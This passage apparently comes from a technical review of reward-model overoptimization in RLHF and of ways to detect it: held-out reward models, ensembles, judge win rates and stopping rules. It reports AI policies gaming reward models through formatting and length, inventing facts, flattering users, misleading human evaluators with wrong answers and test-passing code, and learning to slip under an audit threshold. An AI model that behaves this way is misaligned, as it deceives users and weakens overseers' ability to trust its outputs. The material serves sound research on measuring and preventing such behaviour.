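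Formatting is easier to study than length because a program can remove it without changing the words. Wang and colleagues first looked for behaviors that might earn the extra score. They paired responses that answered the same prompt and had nearly equal gold rewards but very different scores, and a language model described the differences in 228 such pairs. The higher-scoring response tended to have more structured formatting, bulleted key points, closing summaries, disclaimers and lists of outside resources. Self-praise was rare, and the team found no text addressed to the grader.

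They then wrote eight rules, each of which deletes one behavior and leaves the rest of the response unchanged, and scored the edited versions. If deleting the headers and bullets from a response lowers its score by 0.30 and its gold reward by 0.05, the formatting accounts for 0.25 points of unmatched score. Dividing the average of these differences by the average unmatched gain gives the behavior's share of that gain.

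Formatting accounted for 35 percent of the unmatched gain for the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen reward model, and 8 percent for the Llama policy trained against that reward model. Under the Llama reward model, formatting accounted for at most 4 percent for either policy, and lists of resources accounted for about 5 percent.

The Qwen policy learned during training to use formatting to raise its score without an equal rise in the gold reward. At step 100, the formatting share was −20 percent, so formatting still added more to the gold reward than to the score. Best-of-n sampling, which involves no training, showed no score gain from formatting beyond the gain in gold reward.

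Deleting one feature at a time can understate how much formatting raises the score. In the study of reward-model edits, Wang and colleagues edited responses from the Qwen policies after 600 steps, which contained on average about 16 headers or bold phrases and about 15 list markers. Deleting the headers and bold text lowered the score by 0.17 standard deviations, and deleting the list markers lowered it by 0.03. Deleting both lowered it by 0.49, more than twice the sum. Either kind of formatting seems to be enough to keep most of the score.

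With all eight rules applied together, the deletions accounted for only 6 to 30 percent of the unmatched gain, depending on the combination. Adding the length estimates brings the total to at most about half.

The same behavior appears in larger models, though not from PPO. Wang and colleagues compared public checkpoints of Tulu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B. In all three, the share of responses with formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during the DPO stage, then stayed flat through a final stage of reinforcement learning with program-checked rewards.

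### Length and formatting that readers want

Some of these behaviors may deserve the extra score, since people often want a fuller answer and numbered steps can be easier to follow than a dense paragraph. Singhal and colleagues concede that length may reflect informativeness. In the RLOO experiments, closing summaries mostly raised the gold reward more than the reward models' scores, so those models, if anything, scored them too low.

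Crude penalties can also do harm. When Wang and colleagues added a length penalty for the Qwen policy, its answers shrank to 152 tokens, about a third shorter than before training. Two language-model judges preferred them to the starting policy's answers 60.4 percent of the time, compared with 66.6 percent when the policy was trained without the penalty. The judges may be biased toward long answers, but a penalty that makes answers shorter than they were before training probably removes some useful content.

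Whether length helps depends on the question. Kim and Seo separated open-ended questions, such as how to make a good first impression, from closed ones, such as how many films are in the *Fast and Furious* series. On open-ended questions, they rewarded length only in combination with relevance and a lack of repetition. On closed questions, they rewarded similarity to a reference answer. When they used this reward in PPO, the gold reward rose throughout training on both datasets. Treating the two types separately helped most on closed questions, where there is usually little to add after the answer.

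The deletion test's result can be used to check whether the reward model's score for formatting matches readers' preferences. The loss of 0.49 standard deviations is about 1.05 points on the Qwen reward model's original scale. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of that size means the formatted version should win 74 percent of comparisons against the same words without formatting. If people shown such pairs choose the formatted version about that often, the score matches their preferences. If they are close to indifferent, the policy is earning reward for something readers hardly care about.

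Length is harder to isolate because shortening an answer also changes its content. One option is to have people compare several answers to the same prompt and see whether their preference rises with length as fast as the score does. Another is length-controlled judging. Either way, results for open and closed questions should be kept separate, because an improvement on one kind can hide a decline on the other.

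### Invented facts and unanswered questions

Changes in content can matter more than changes in form, but a program can't delete an invented fact as cleanly as it can delete a bullet point. Wang and colleagues therefore asked their policies questions designed to expose particular behaviors. One set had 300 factual questions. Another had questions about 300 studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies that don't exist, including the provisions of a "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". The honest response to these is that the policy can't verify the item. A language model labeled the responses, and a manual check of 50 labels found one borderline case.

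| Policy | Factual questions: correct | Factual questions: no answer | Nonexistent items: invented details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama, before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen, trained with Qwen reward model | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama, trained with Qwen reward model | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen, trained with Llama reward model | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, trained with Llama reward model | 2% | 98% | 30% |

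Policies trained with the Qwen reward model answered nearly everything and invented details about almost every nonexistent item. The starting policies already did this most of the time, so training strengthened an existing tendency. Policies trained with the Llama reward model changed much more. They left most factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead, so they also invented far less.

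The reward models' scores explain much of this. On the starting policies' responses, the Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty. The Llama reward model scored the two about equally for the Qwen policy, and after training it scored invented details lower. The scores explain the Llama policy's behavior less well. Before training, the Llama reward model scored that policy's invented details 0.56 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty, yet invention fell from 95 to 30 percent. Advice on how to look something up may have scored higher than either invention or an admission of uncertainty, but the reported comparison doesn't show whether it did.

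The reward curves show little of this, so someone choosing between the two Qwen policies would have to read their outputs. The unmatched share of the score gain was nearly the same with both reward models, at 41 and 43 percent, but one policy answers confidently about laws that don't exist, and the other refuses to answer two-thirds of ordinary factual questions.

The team also used the 300 factual questions to test *sycophancy*, or telling people what they seem to want to hear. They asked each question in several forms, including one in which the user tentatively suggests a wrong answer. Responses that adopted the suggestion had gold rewards 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower than those that didn't, but the reward model scored both about the same. As the covariance argument predicts for a behavior with no score advantage, training barely changed how often the policies followed the suggestion.

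### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a rewarded feature in a commercial product. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent, mostly in harmless metaphors. The company traced the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

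To find out why its model used the words "goblin" and "gremlin", OpenAI compared responses to the same task from reinforcement learning, with and without those words. In 76.2 percent of the datasets checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the responses with the words higher. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher, and refers only to "RL training" without identifying the algorithm as PPO.

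Training applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but creature words also became more common without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. Later models can learn such a habit if developers reuse sampled responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the training data.

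According to OpenAI, users and employees noticed the problem by reading responses, not from a failing evaluation or a spike in a training metric. A reward curve would have been of little use, since a small bonus for an occasional word looks the same as any other small gain.

### When people approve of wrong answers

In all the cases so far, a careful reader could in principle see that the higher-scoring responses weren't much better. The problem is harder to spot when the reward model correctly predicts people's approval but the people are mistaken.

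Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with PPO in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). This Wen is not the one who led the earlier study of reward-model accuracy. One task was to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for the choice, and the other was to write Python programs. For the questions, the team used two learned reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest unit tests and 0 otherwise, which imitated how the evaluators checked code in a pilot study.

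The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Correctness barely changed after PPO, but approval rose in all three setups:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
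| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two unit tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so every answer it compares is wrong. The evaluators put at least as much effort into the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests for them.

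The trained models' arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence more believable. Their programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on small tests, which the programs often passed. For one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the starting model's program. When the team rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

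However, the experiment has serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that it cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from the shortened passages. The reward models received no passage. In this setup, a policy could hardly learn to answer correctly and could only improve by arguing more persuasively.

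Chandna and colleagues then reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer Llama model, full passages for both the policy and the reward model, and reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during PPO. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the text. They had the computing budget for only a few runs and didn't repeat the human study. The programming task has a milder form of the same flaw, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

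The original team defends the missing information as part of the design, since human judges in earlier work didn't have the whole passage either. The setup is a fair model of some real supervision, but the paper presents it as standard practice, and standard pipelines don't hide the source text from the policy. The human results are still useful evidence that reward scores and human approval can both rise with no gain in correctness, because real evaluators approved many more wrong answers after PPO. This seems most likely when neither the reward model nor the evaluator can check the answer, but we can't tell from the experiment how common it is in ordinary training.

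### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are often informative but can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI doesn't name the algorithm or give measurements in the post, so readers can't tell from it how much the ratings contributed.

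If users give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, a reward signal built on those ratings favors agreeable answers, and training can make them more common. In the RLOO experiment, by contrast, agreeing with a user's wrong answer earned no extra score and so didn't become more common.

OpenAI's usual checks did not catch the sycophancy. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive numbers. It began to withdraw the update on April 28 and has since said that it will block a launch over concerns like the testers' even when the metrics look good.

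## Checks that test whether people prefer the new responses

The most direct way to test whether people prefer a policy's new responses is to show them old and new ones side by side. This takes hundreds of judgments per checkpoint, which is too slow and expensive to do throughout a run. Cheaper checks can show which checkpoints are worth judging this way, and several use only numbers the training program already has.

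### Curves that cost almost nothing

Four useful companions to the score are KL divergence, response length, the share of unfinished responses and entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens $v$:

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v) \log \pi(v).$$

An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a 99-to-1 choice has 0.06. When entropy falls, responses become more alike. A fifth curve shows the spread of scores among responses to the same prompt. It requires extra sampling, because PPO usually generates only one response per prompt.

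In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) recommend watching KL divergence, response length and perplexity during PPO. They found these more informative about training stability than the reward or the loss. Perplexity is low when a model assigns high probability to each token of a text.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, describe a run in which rising response length was a clear warning sign. They used GRPO, not PPO, to train an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was a hand-written formula that counted citations, legal terms and words. It rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while average length rose from 136 tokens to about 250, just under the limit of 256. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90 to 11 percent, and accuracy fell from 50 to 7 percent. The policy may have learned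 to avoid answering, or its responses may have reached the token limit before the answer line. Sampling from the policy again with a higher limit would distinguish between these explanations, but they leave that test to future work.

It also helps to plot the score separately for each kind of prompt and compare it with the scores in the reward model's training data. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did this at Anthropic after some of their PPO policies began to recommend therapy to anyone who expressed even slight displeasure. The policy's scores had reached the upper end of the training data's range on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, but were still well inside that range on ordinary requests. The policy was over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness, which a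 single average would have hidden. The team partly corrected the imbalance by training on a larger share of ordinary requests.

None of these curves has a threshold that indicates a problem in every run. Bai and colleagues note that RLHF tends to lower entropy, so a decline can be normal. A given KL means different things for short and long responses. A policy can also invent facts in fluent prose of ordinary length without changing any of the curves.

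### A held-out reward model

A reward model not used in PPO training can provide a second assessment of the policy. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They ran PPO against one and scored the policy with the other. To make the scores comparable, they centered both reward models on a common set of held-out samples.

The scores from the two reward models stayed close for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the held-out one did, because the policy was exploiting errors that came from the training model's half of the data. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

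This check needs a second reward model and enough comparisons to train both. A widening gap between their scores is a good reason to look more closely, but close agreement is weak evidence of quality because, as Bai and colleagues point out, both models can make the same mistake.

How often that happens depends on what the reward models have in common. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

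Reward models disagreed much more about responses that one of them had selected. When a reward model picked the best of several responses, reward models built on the same pretrained copy also scored the pick highly, but those built on other copies scored it significantly lower. PPO increased the disagreement, especially with a weak KL penalty. A held-out reward model therefore detects more errors if it is built on a different pretrained model. Bai and colleagues built both of their reward models on models with the same pretraining data, so Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that the experiment understated the problem.

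An evaluator can also understate overoptimization if it was trained on the same comparisons as the reward model used in PPO. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their PPO policies with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons and with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on them. PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization, with win rates that fell as the policies' KL divergence from the reference model grew.

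### Ensembles

Several reward models can also score each response during training. If their errors differ, combining their scores cautiously keeps the policy from getting a high reward for a response that only one model overrates.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with five small reward models that differed only in their random seed. A much larger reward model served as the gold reward and supplied the training labels, a quarter of which the team flipped in the noisy version of the experiment. They compared three rules for combining scores. Suppose four reward models give a response 2 points and the fifth wrongly gives it 7:

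| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Mean | 3 |
| Minimum | 2 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 |

The error raises the mean by a point, has no effect on the minimum, and lowers the score under the variance rule.

Under PPO without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. With a small KL coefficient of 0.01, they prevented it with almost no loss of gold reward. Preventing it with a single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably limited the gold reward.

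Eisenstein and colleagues used preference labels from people and reached a more cautious conclusion. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did best. In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, the larger reward model scored the selected summary above the supervised model's 85.3 percent of the time when a single reward model was used for selection. This rose to 87.3 percent with an ensemble built from one pretrained copy and 90 percent with an ensemble built from five pretrained copies.

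But all the members shared some errors. In the preference data, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected assistant responses contained lists. After PPO, the figure was roughly 50 percent for three of the five reward models and for the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length under the ensemble. The reward models had all extended the same pattern beyond their training data, so their scores were similar and the variance penalty was small. Disagreement within an ensemble is a useful warning, but it doesn't reveal errors that all the members share.

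Ensembles also need a fix for the prompt offset. If each reward model adds a different constant to a prompt's scores, the lowest score may come from the one with the lowest constant, whatever it "thinks" of the response. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small multiple of

$$\big(r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r)\big)^2$$

to the reward model's loss, which pulls the two scores in each comparison toward opposite sides of zero.

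Five reward models take about five times the computation of one. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less computation, such as one shared network with several output layers or several small sets of add-on weights. The reward models in these designs share their pretraining, so they probably also share many errors.

### Comparing responses side by side

A direct comparison uses prompts that the policy never trained on. For each prompt, a judge chooses between a response sampled from the starting policy and one sampled from a checkpoint. Plotting the win rates of several checkpoints against KL shows whether quality is still rising. A single win rate of 57 percent can't show this, because quality could be rising or falling at that point.

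The number of comparisons depends on the size of the improvement. To distinguish a true win rate $p$ from 50 percent in 80 percent of experiments, at the usual 5 percent significance level, one needs about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

comparisons.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |
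| 70% | 47 |

Each comparison should use a different prompt. Having five people judge the same pair makes the verdict on that pair more reliable, but it doesn't replace testing five prompts. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons when the worker was unsure, which is reasonable as long as the number of ties appears next to the win rate. With ties excluded, a policy that wins 120 comparisons, loses 80 and ties 800 has a 60 percent win rate, even though most readers would hardly notice the difference between the two sets of responses.

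Choosing between two checkpoints takes fewer comparisons if they are compared with each other instead of with the starting policy. Suppose one beats the starting policy 60 percent of the time and the other 55 percent. Telling these win rates apart takes about 1,530 comparisons per checkpoint if each is tested on separate prompts. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the better checkpoint should win 55 percent of direct comparisons, and about 750 direct comparisons are enough to detect that advantage.

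Human labelers are the right judges of whether people prefer the new responses, but they disagree a lot. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63 percent of the comparisons that Bai and colleagues checked. A win rate from one group may not apply to another, so the labelers should resemble the intended readers.

### Using a language model as the judge

A language model can judge thousands of pairs in the time that people need for a few dozen, so it is practical at every checkpoint. Its mistakes also make real improvements harder to detect. If a judge picks the wrong response 15 percent of the time at random, about as often as the judges in Wang and colleagues' RLOO experiments disagreed with the gold reward, a true win rate of 55 percent appears as

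$$0.85 \times 0.55 + 0.15 \times 0.45 = 0.535,$$

and the number of comparisons needed rises from 780 to about 1,600. Random mistakes only pull the win rate toward 50 percent. Systematic ones can push it in either direction, and no number of comparisons removes them.

Bias from the order of the responses is the easiest to correct. Suppose a judge picks whichever response comes first 60 percent of the time when the two are equally good. If the new response always comes first, a policy that hasn't improved appears to win 60 percent of comparisons. Showing every pair in both orders cancels this bias. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled eight verdicts in each order and took the majority of all sixteen. The sixteen verdicts still count as one comparison, because they concern one prompt.

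Judges may also favor text from models related to them. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that language models favor their own writing, and a 2026 result by Li and colleagues that they favor models trained on data from a related model. Wang and colleagues measured a similar bias in reward models. Reward models from the policy's own family overrated its responses by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations more than those from other families did. The bias existed before any optimization, and neither best-of-n sampling nor RLOO exploited it further. If judges behave the same way, the bias should mostly cancel when both responses come from checkpoints of one policy. It wouldn't cancel in a comparison with human writing or with another family's model, so a judge from an unrelated family is safer.

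**Length** needs its own correction. One can fit the judge's choices with

$$P(\text{new response wins}) = \sigma\!\left(a + b \log \frac{L_{\text{new}}}{L_{\text{old}}}\right),$$

where $L$ is length in tokens. The estimated win rate at equal length is $\sigma(a)$. If $a = 0.1$, $b = 0.5$ and the new responses are 1.5 times as long, the raw win rate is about 58 percent but the equal-length one is 52 percent. Some of the extra length may be useful, so it is better to report both numbers than to treat the lower one as the truth.

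### Predicted and observed win rates

The predicted win rate is the average of the sigmoid of the score gap across all pairs. The difference between it and the observed win rate, which is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the new response, shows how far the reward curve can still be trusted.

Bai and colleagues compared crowdworkers' preferences with the reward model's scores at several points in a PPO run. They expressed both as Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, with one point of reward-model score corresponding to about 174 Elo points. The ratings from crowdworkers rose significantly during training, but the reward model's scores predicted a much larger rise.

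Much of the gap arose because the reward model scored different text from what the crowdworkers judged, not because of exploited errors. The predictions came from responses to fixed prompts, which ended in the middle of conversations that other models had written, while the crowdworkers had whole conversations with the policies they were judging. When the team scored those conversations instead, a large part of the gap disappeared. The reward model should therefore score exactly the pairs that the judge compares.

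Bai and colleagues give another reason to compare each checkpoint directly with the starting policy. Adding up many small predicted gains can exaggerate the total. If the reward model scores checkpoint C two points above B and B two points above A, C's actual lead over A may be less than four points, even if the model is right about each step.

A simple summary is the share of the predicted advantage that the judge confirms:

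$$\text{confirmed share} = \frac{\text{observed win rate} - 50\%}{\text{predicted win rate} - 50\%}.$$

If the scores predict a 75 percent win rate for the new responses and the judge prefers them 65 percent of the time, the confirmed share is 0.6. This number needs a baseline, because most reward models are imperfectly calibrated and most judges are noisy even before PPO starts. The baseline comes from sampling two responses per prompt from the starting policy and treating the higher-scoring one as the new response. If the confirmed share is 0.7 at baseline and still about 0.7 at step 500, the score predicts the judge's preferences roughly as well as it did at the start. If it has dropped to 0.2, the judge's preferences don't reflect most of the recent gain in score. A negative value means the judge prefers the old responses. Early in a run, when the predicted win rate is close to 50 percent,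 the ratio is too noisy to use.

### Patterns across the checks

The checks are more informative together than separately. Here are some common combinations, with a test that would help to explain each one:

| Pattern | Likely explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Score up, length up, win rate flat | The reward model overrates length | Estimate the win rate at equal length |
| Score up, length near the limit, more unfinished responses | Length earns more than finishing does, or the limit is too low | Sample again with a higher limit |
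| Score up, held-out score flat | The policy exploits errors in one reward model | Read the responses on which the two scores differ most |
| Both scores up, win rate down | The reward models share an error, or the judge is biased | Have people compare a sample of the pairs |
| Score and KL up sharply, entropy near zero | The policy repeats a few high-scoring phrases | Count phrases that recur across unrelated prompts |
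| Score and win rate up, fewer unfinished responses | The policy has learned to finish | Compare only pairs in which both responses are complete |
| Score flat, little spread within prompts | Responses are nearly identical, or the reward model can't separate them | Read several responses to one prompt |
| Score flat, KL rising | Updates are mostly noise, or gains and losses cancel | Plot the score by type of prompt |
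| Score flat, win rate up | Normalization hides the gain, or the win rate is a lucky draw | Plot the raw score and repeat the comparison on new prompts |

When the reward rises and evaluation results fall, Verma first plots each component of the reward separately and audits the policy's behavior. His runs used program-checked rewards and mostly GRPO. In one of them, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

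### A worked stopping decision

Suppose a team runs PPO on a chat model whose responses average 200 tokens and saves a checkpoint every 300 steps. Before training, it sets aside 800 prompts for development and another 800 for a final test. It picks a judge model from an unrelated family and measures a baseline confirmed share of 0.70.

The team also writes down a stopping rule. A checkpoint counts as an improvement if its win rate against the starting policy is at least 2 percentage points higher than that of the last checkpoint that counted. The run stops after two checkpoints in a row without an improvement, and the last checkpoint that counted becomes the candidate.

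These are the invented results on the development prompts:

| Step | Gain in score | Gain in held-out score | KL (nats) | Tokens | Predicted win rate | Judge's win rate | Confirmed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 6 | 210 | 61% | 58% | 0.73 |
| 600 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 15 | 240 | 70% | 63% | 0.65 |
| 900 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 27 | 310 | 76% | 64% | 0.54 |
| 1,200 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 42 | 420 | 81% | 61% | 0.35 |

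Step 600 is a clear improvement on step 300. The win rate at step 900 is only 1 point higher than at step 600, which is less than its standard error of 1.7 points, so step 900 doesn't count as an improvement. At step 1,200 the win rate is lower than at step 600. The run stops there, with step 600 as the candidate, although the reward-model score has risen by about the same amount at every checkpoint.

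The other columns support this decision. After step 600, the held-out score levels off and responses get much longer. At equal length, the judge's win rate is 61 percent for step 600 and 58 percent for step 900. None of these differences would be convincing alone, but they all favor step 600.

The rule would also stop a run that was still improving by half a point per checkpoint, because 800 prompts are too few to reliably detect such small gains. A team that cares about them needs to use more prompts or wait for more checkpoints before stopping.

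People then compare the candidate's responses with the starting policy's on the 800 final prompts, and they prefer the candidate's on 472, or 59 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 56 to 62 percent, below the 70 percent predicted from the reward-model scores. The team can reasonably claim that people like these labelers prefer the new responses on prompts like these.

If people had preferred the candidate only 52 percent of the time, the interval would have included 50 percent and the team would have had no basis for that claim. It would then be sensible to collect comparisons between the policy's current responses and train a new reward model on them. Bai and colleagues tested this approach with two datasets of equal size, and crowdworkers preferred the policy whose reward model was trained partly on newer policies' responses.

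### When the comparison becomes the target

One could object that choosing checkpoints by their win rate makes the win rate a target, like the reward-model score. A high win rate may then reflect the judge's weaknesses instead of better responses.

Using a judge to choose among four checkpoints optimizes against the judge much less than PPO optimizes against the reward model, because PPO updates the policy thousands of times to raise the score, while choosing a checkpoint doesn't change the policy. But teams usually reuse the same judge and prompts to choose learning rates, reward models and KL coefficients, and the effect of these choices accumulates. With 800 prompts, the measured win rate of the top scorer among 20 equally good candidates is about 3 percentage points too high, and among 200 about 5 points, if their errors are independent. A judge that favors long responses will also keep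 selecting settings that produce them.

The pressure gets stronger if the check becomes part of the reward. Wang and colleagues tried this in RLOO runs by auditing some responses during training. An audited response received its gold reward, minus a penalty if its score was too far above the gold reward. In one version, they audited every response whose score from the training reward model exceeded its score from another family's reward model by more than a fixed threshold. They found a small excess of responses just below the threshold, which they call a first sign that policies learn to evade a rule they can anticipate. Random audits, which have no such threshold, worked as well per audit.

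The final test set is the main protection, provided that the team uses it only once, because fresh prompts remove the luck that comes from choosing the best of many candidates. The judge's biases would carry over to fresh prompts, so in the example people do the final judging instead of the model that chose the checkpoint. The test measures only the chosen checkpoint, so the team could still have rejected a better one without knowing it.

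If the result is disappointing and the team tests another checkpoint on the same 800 prompts, those prompts become a second development set. The same happens if the team adds the comparisons to the next reward model's training data. A team that plans several rounds of training therefore needs a separate set of unused prompts for each round.
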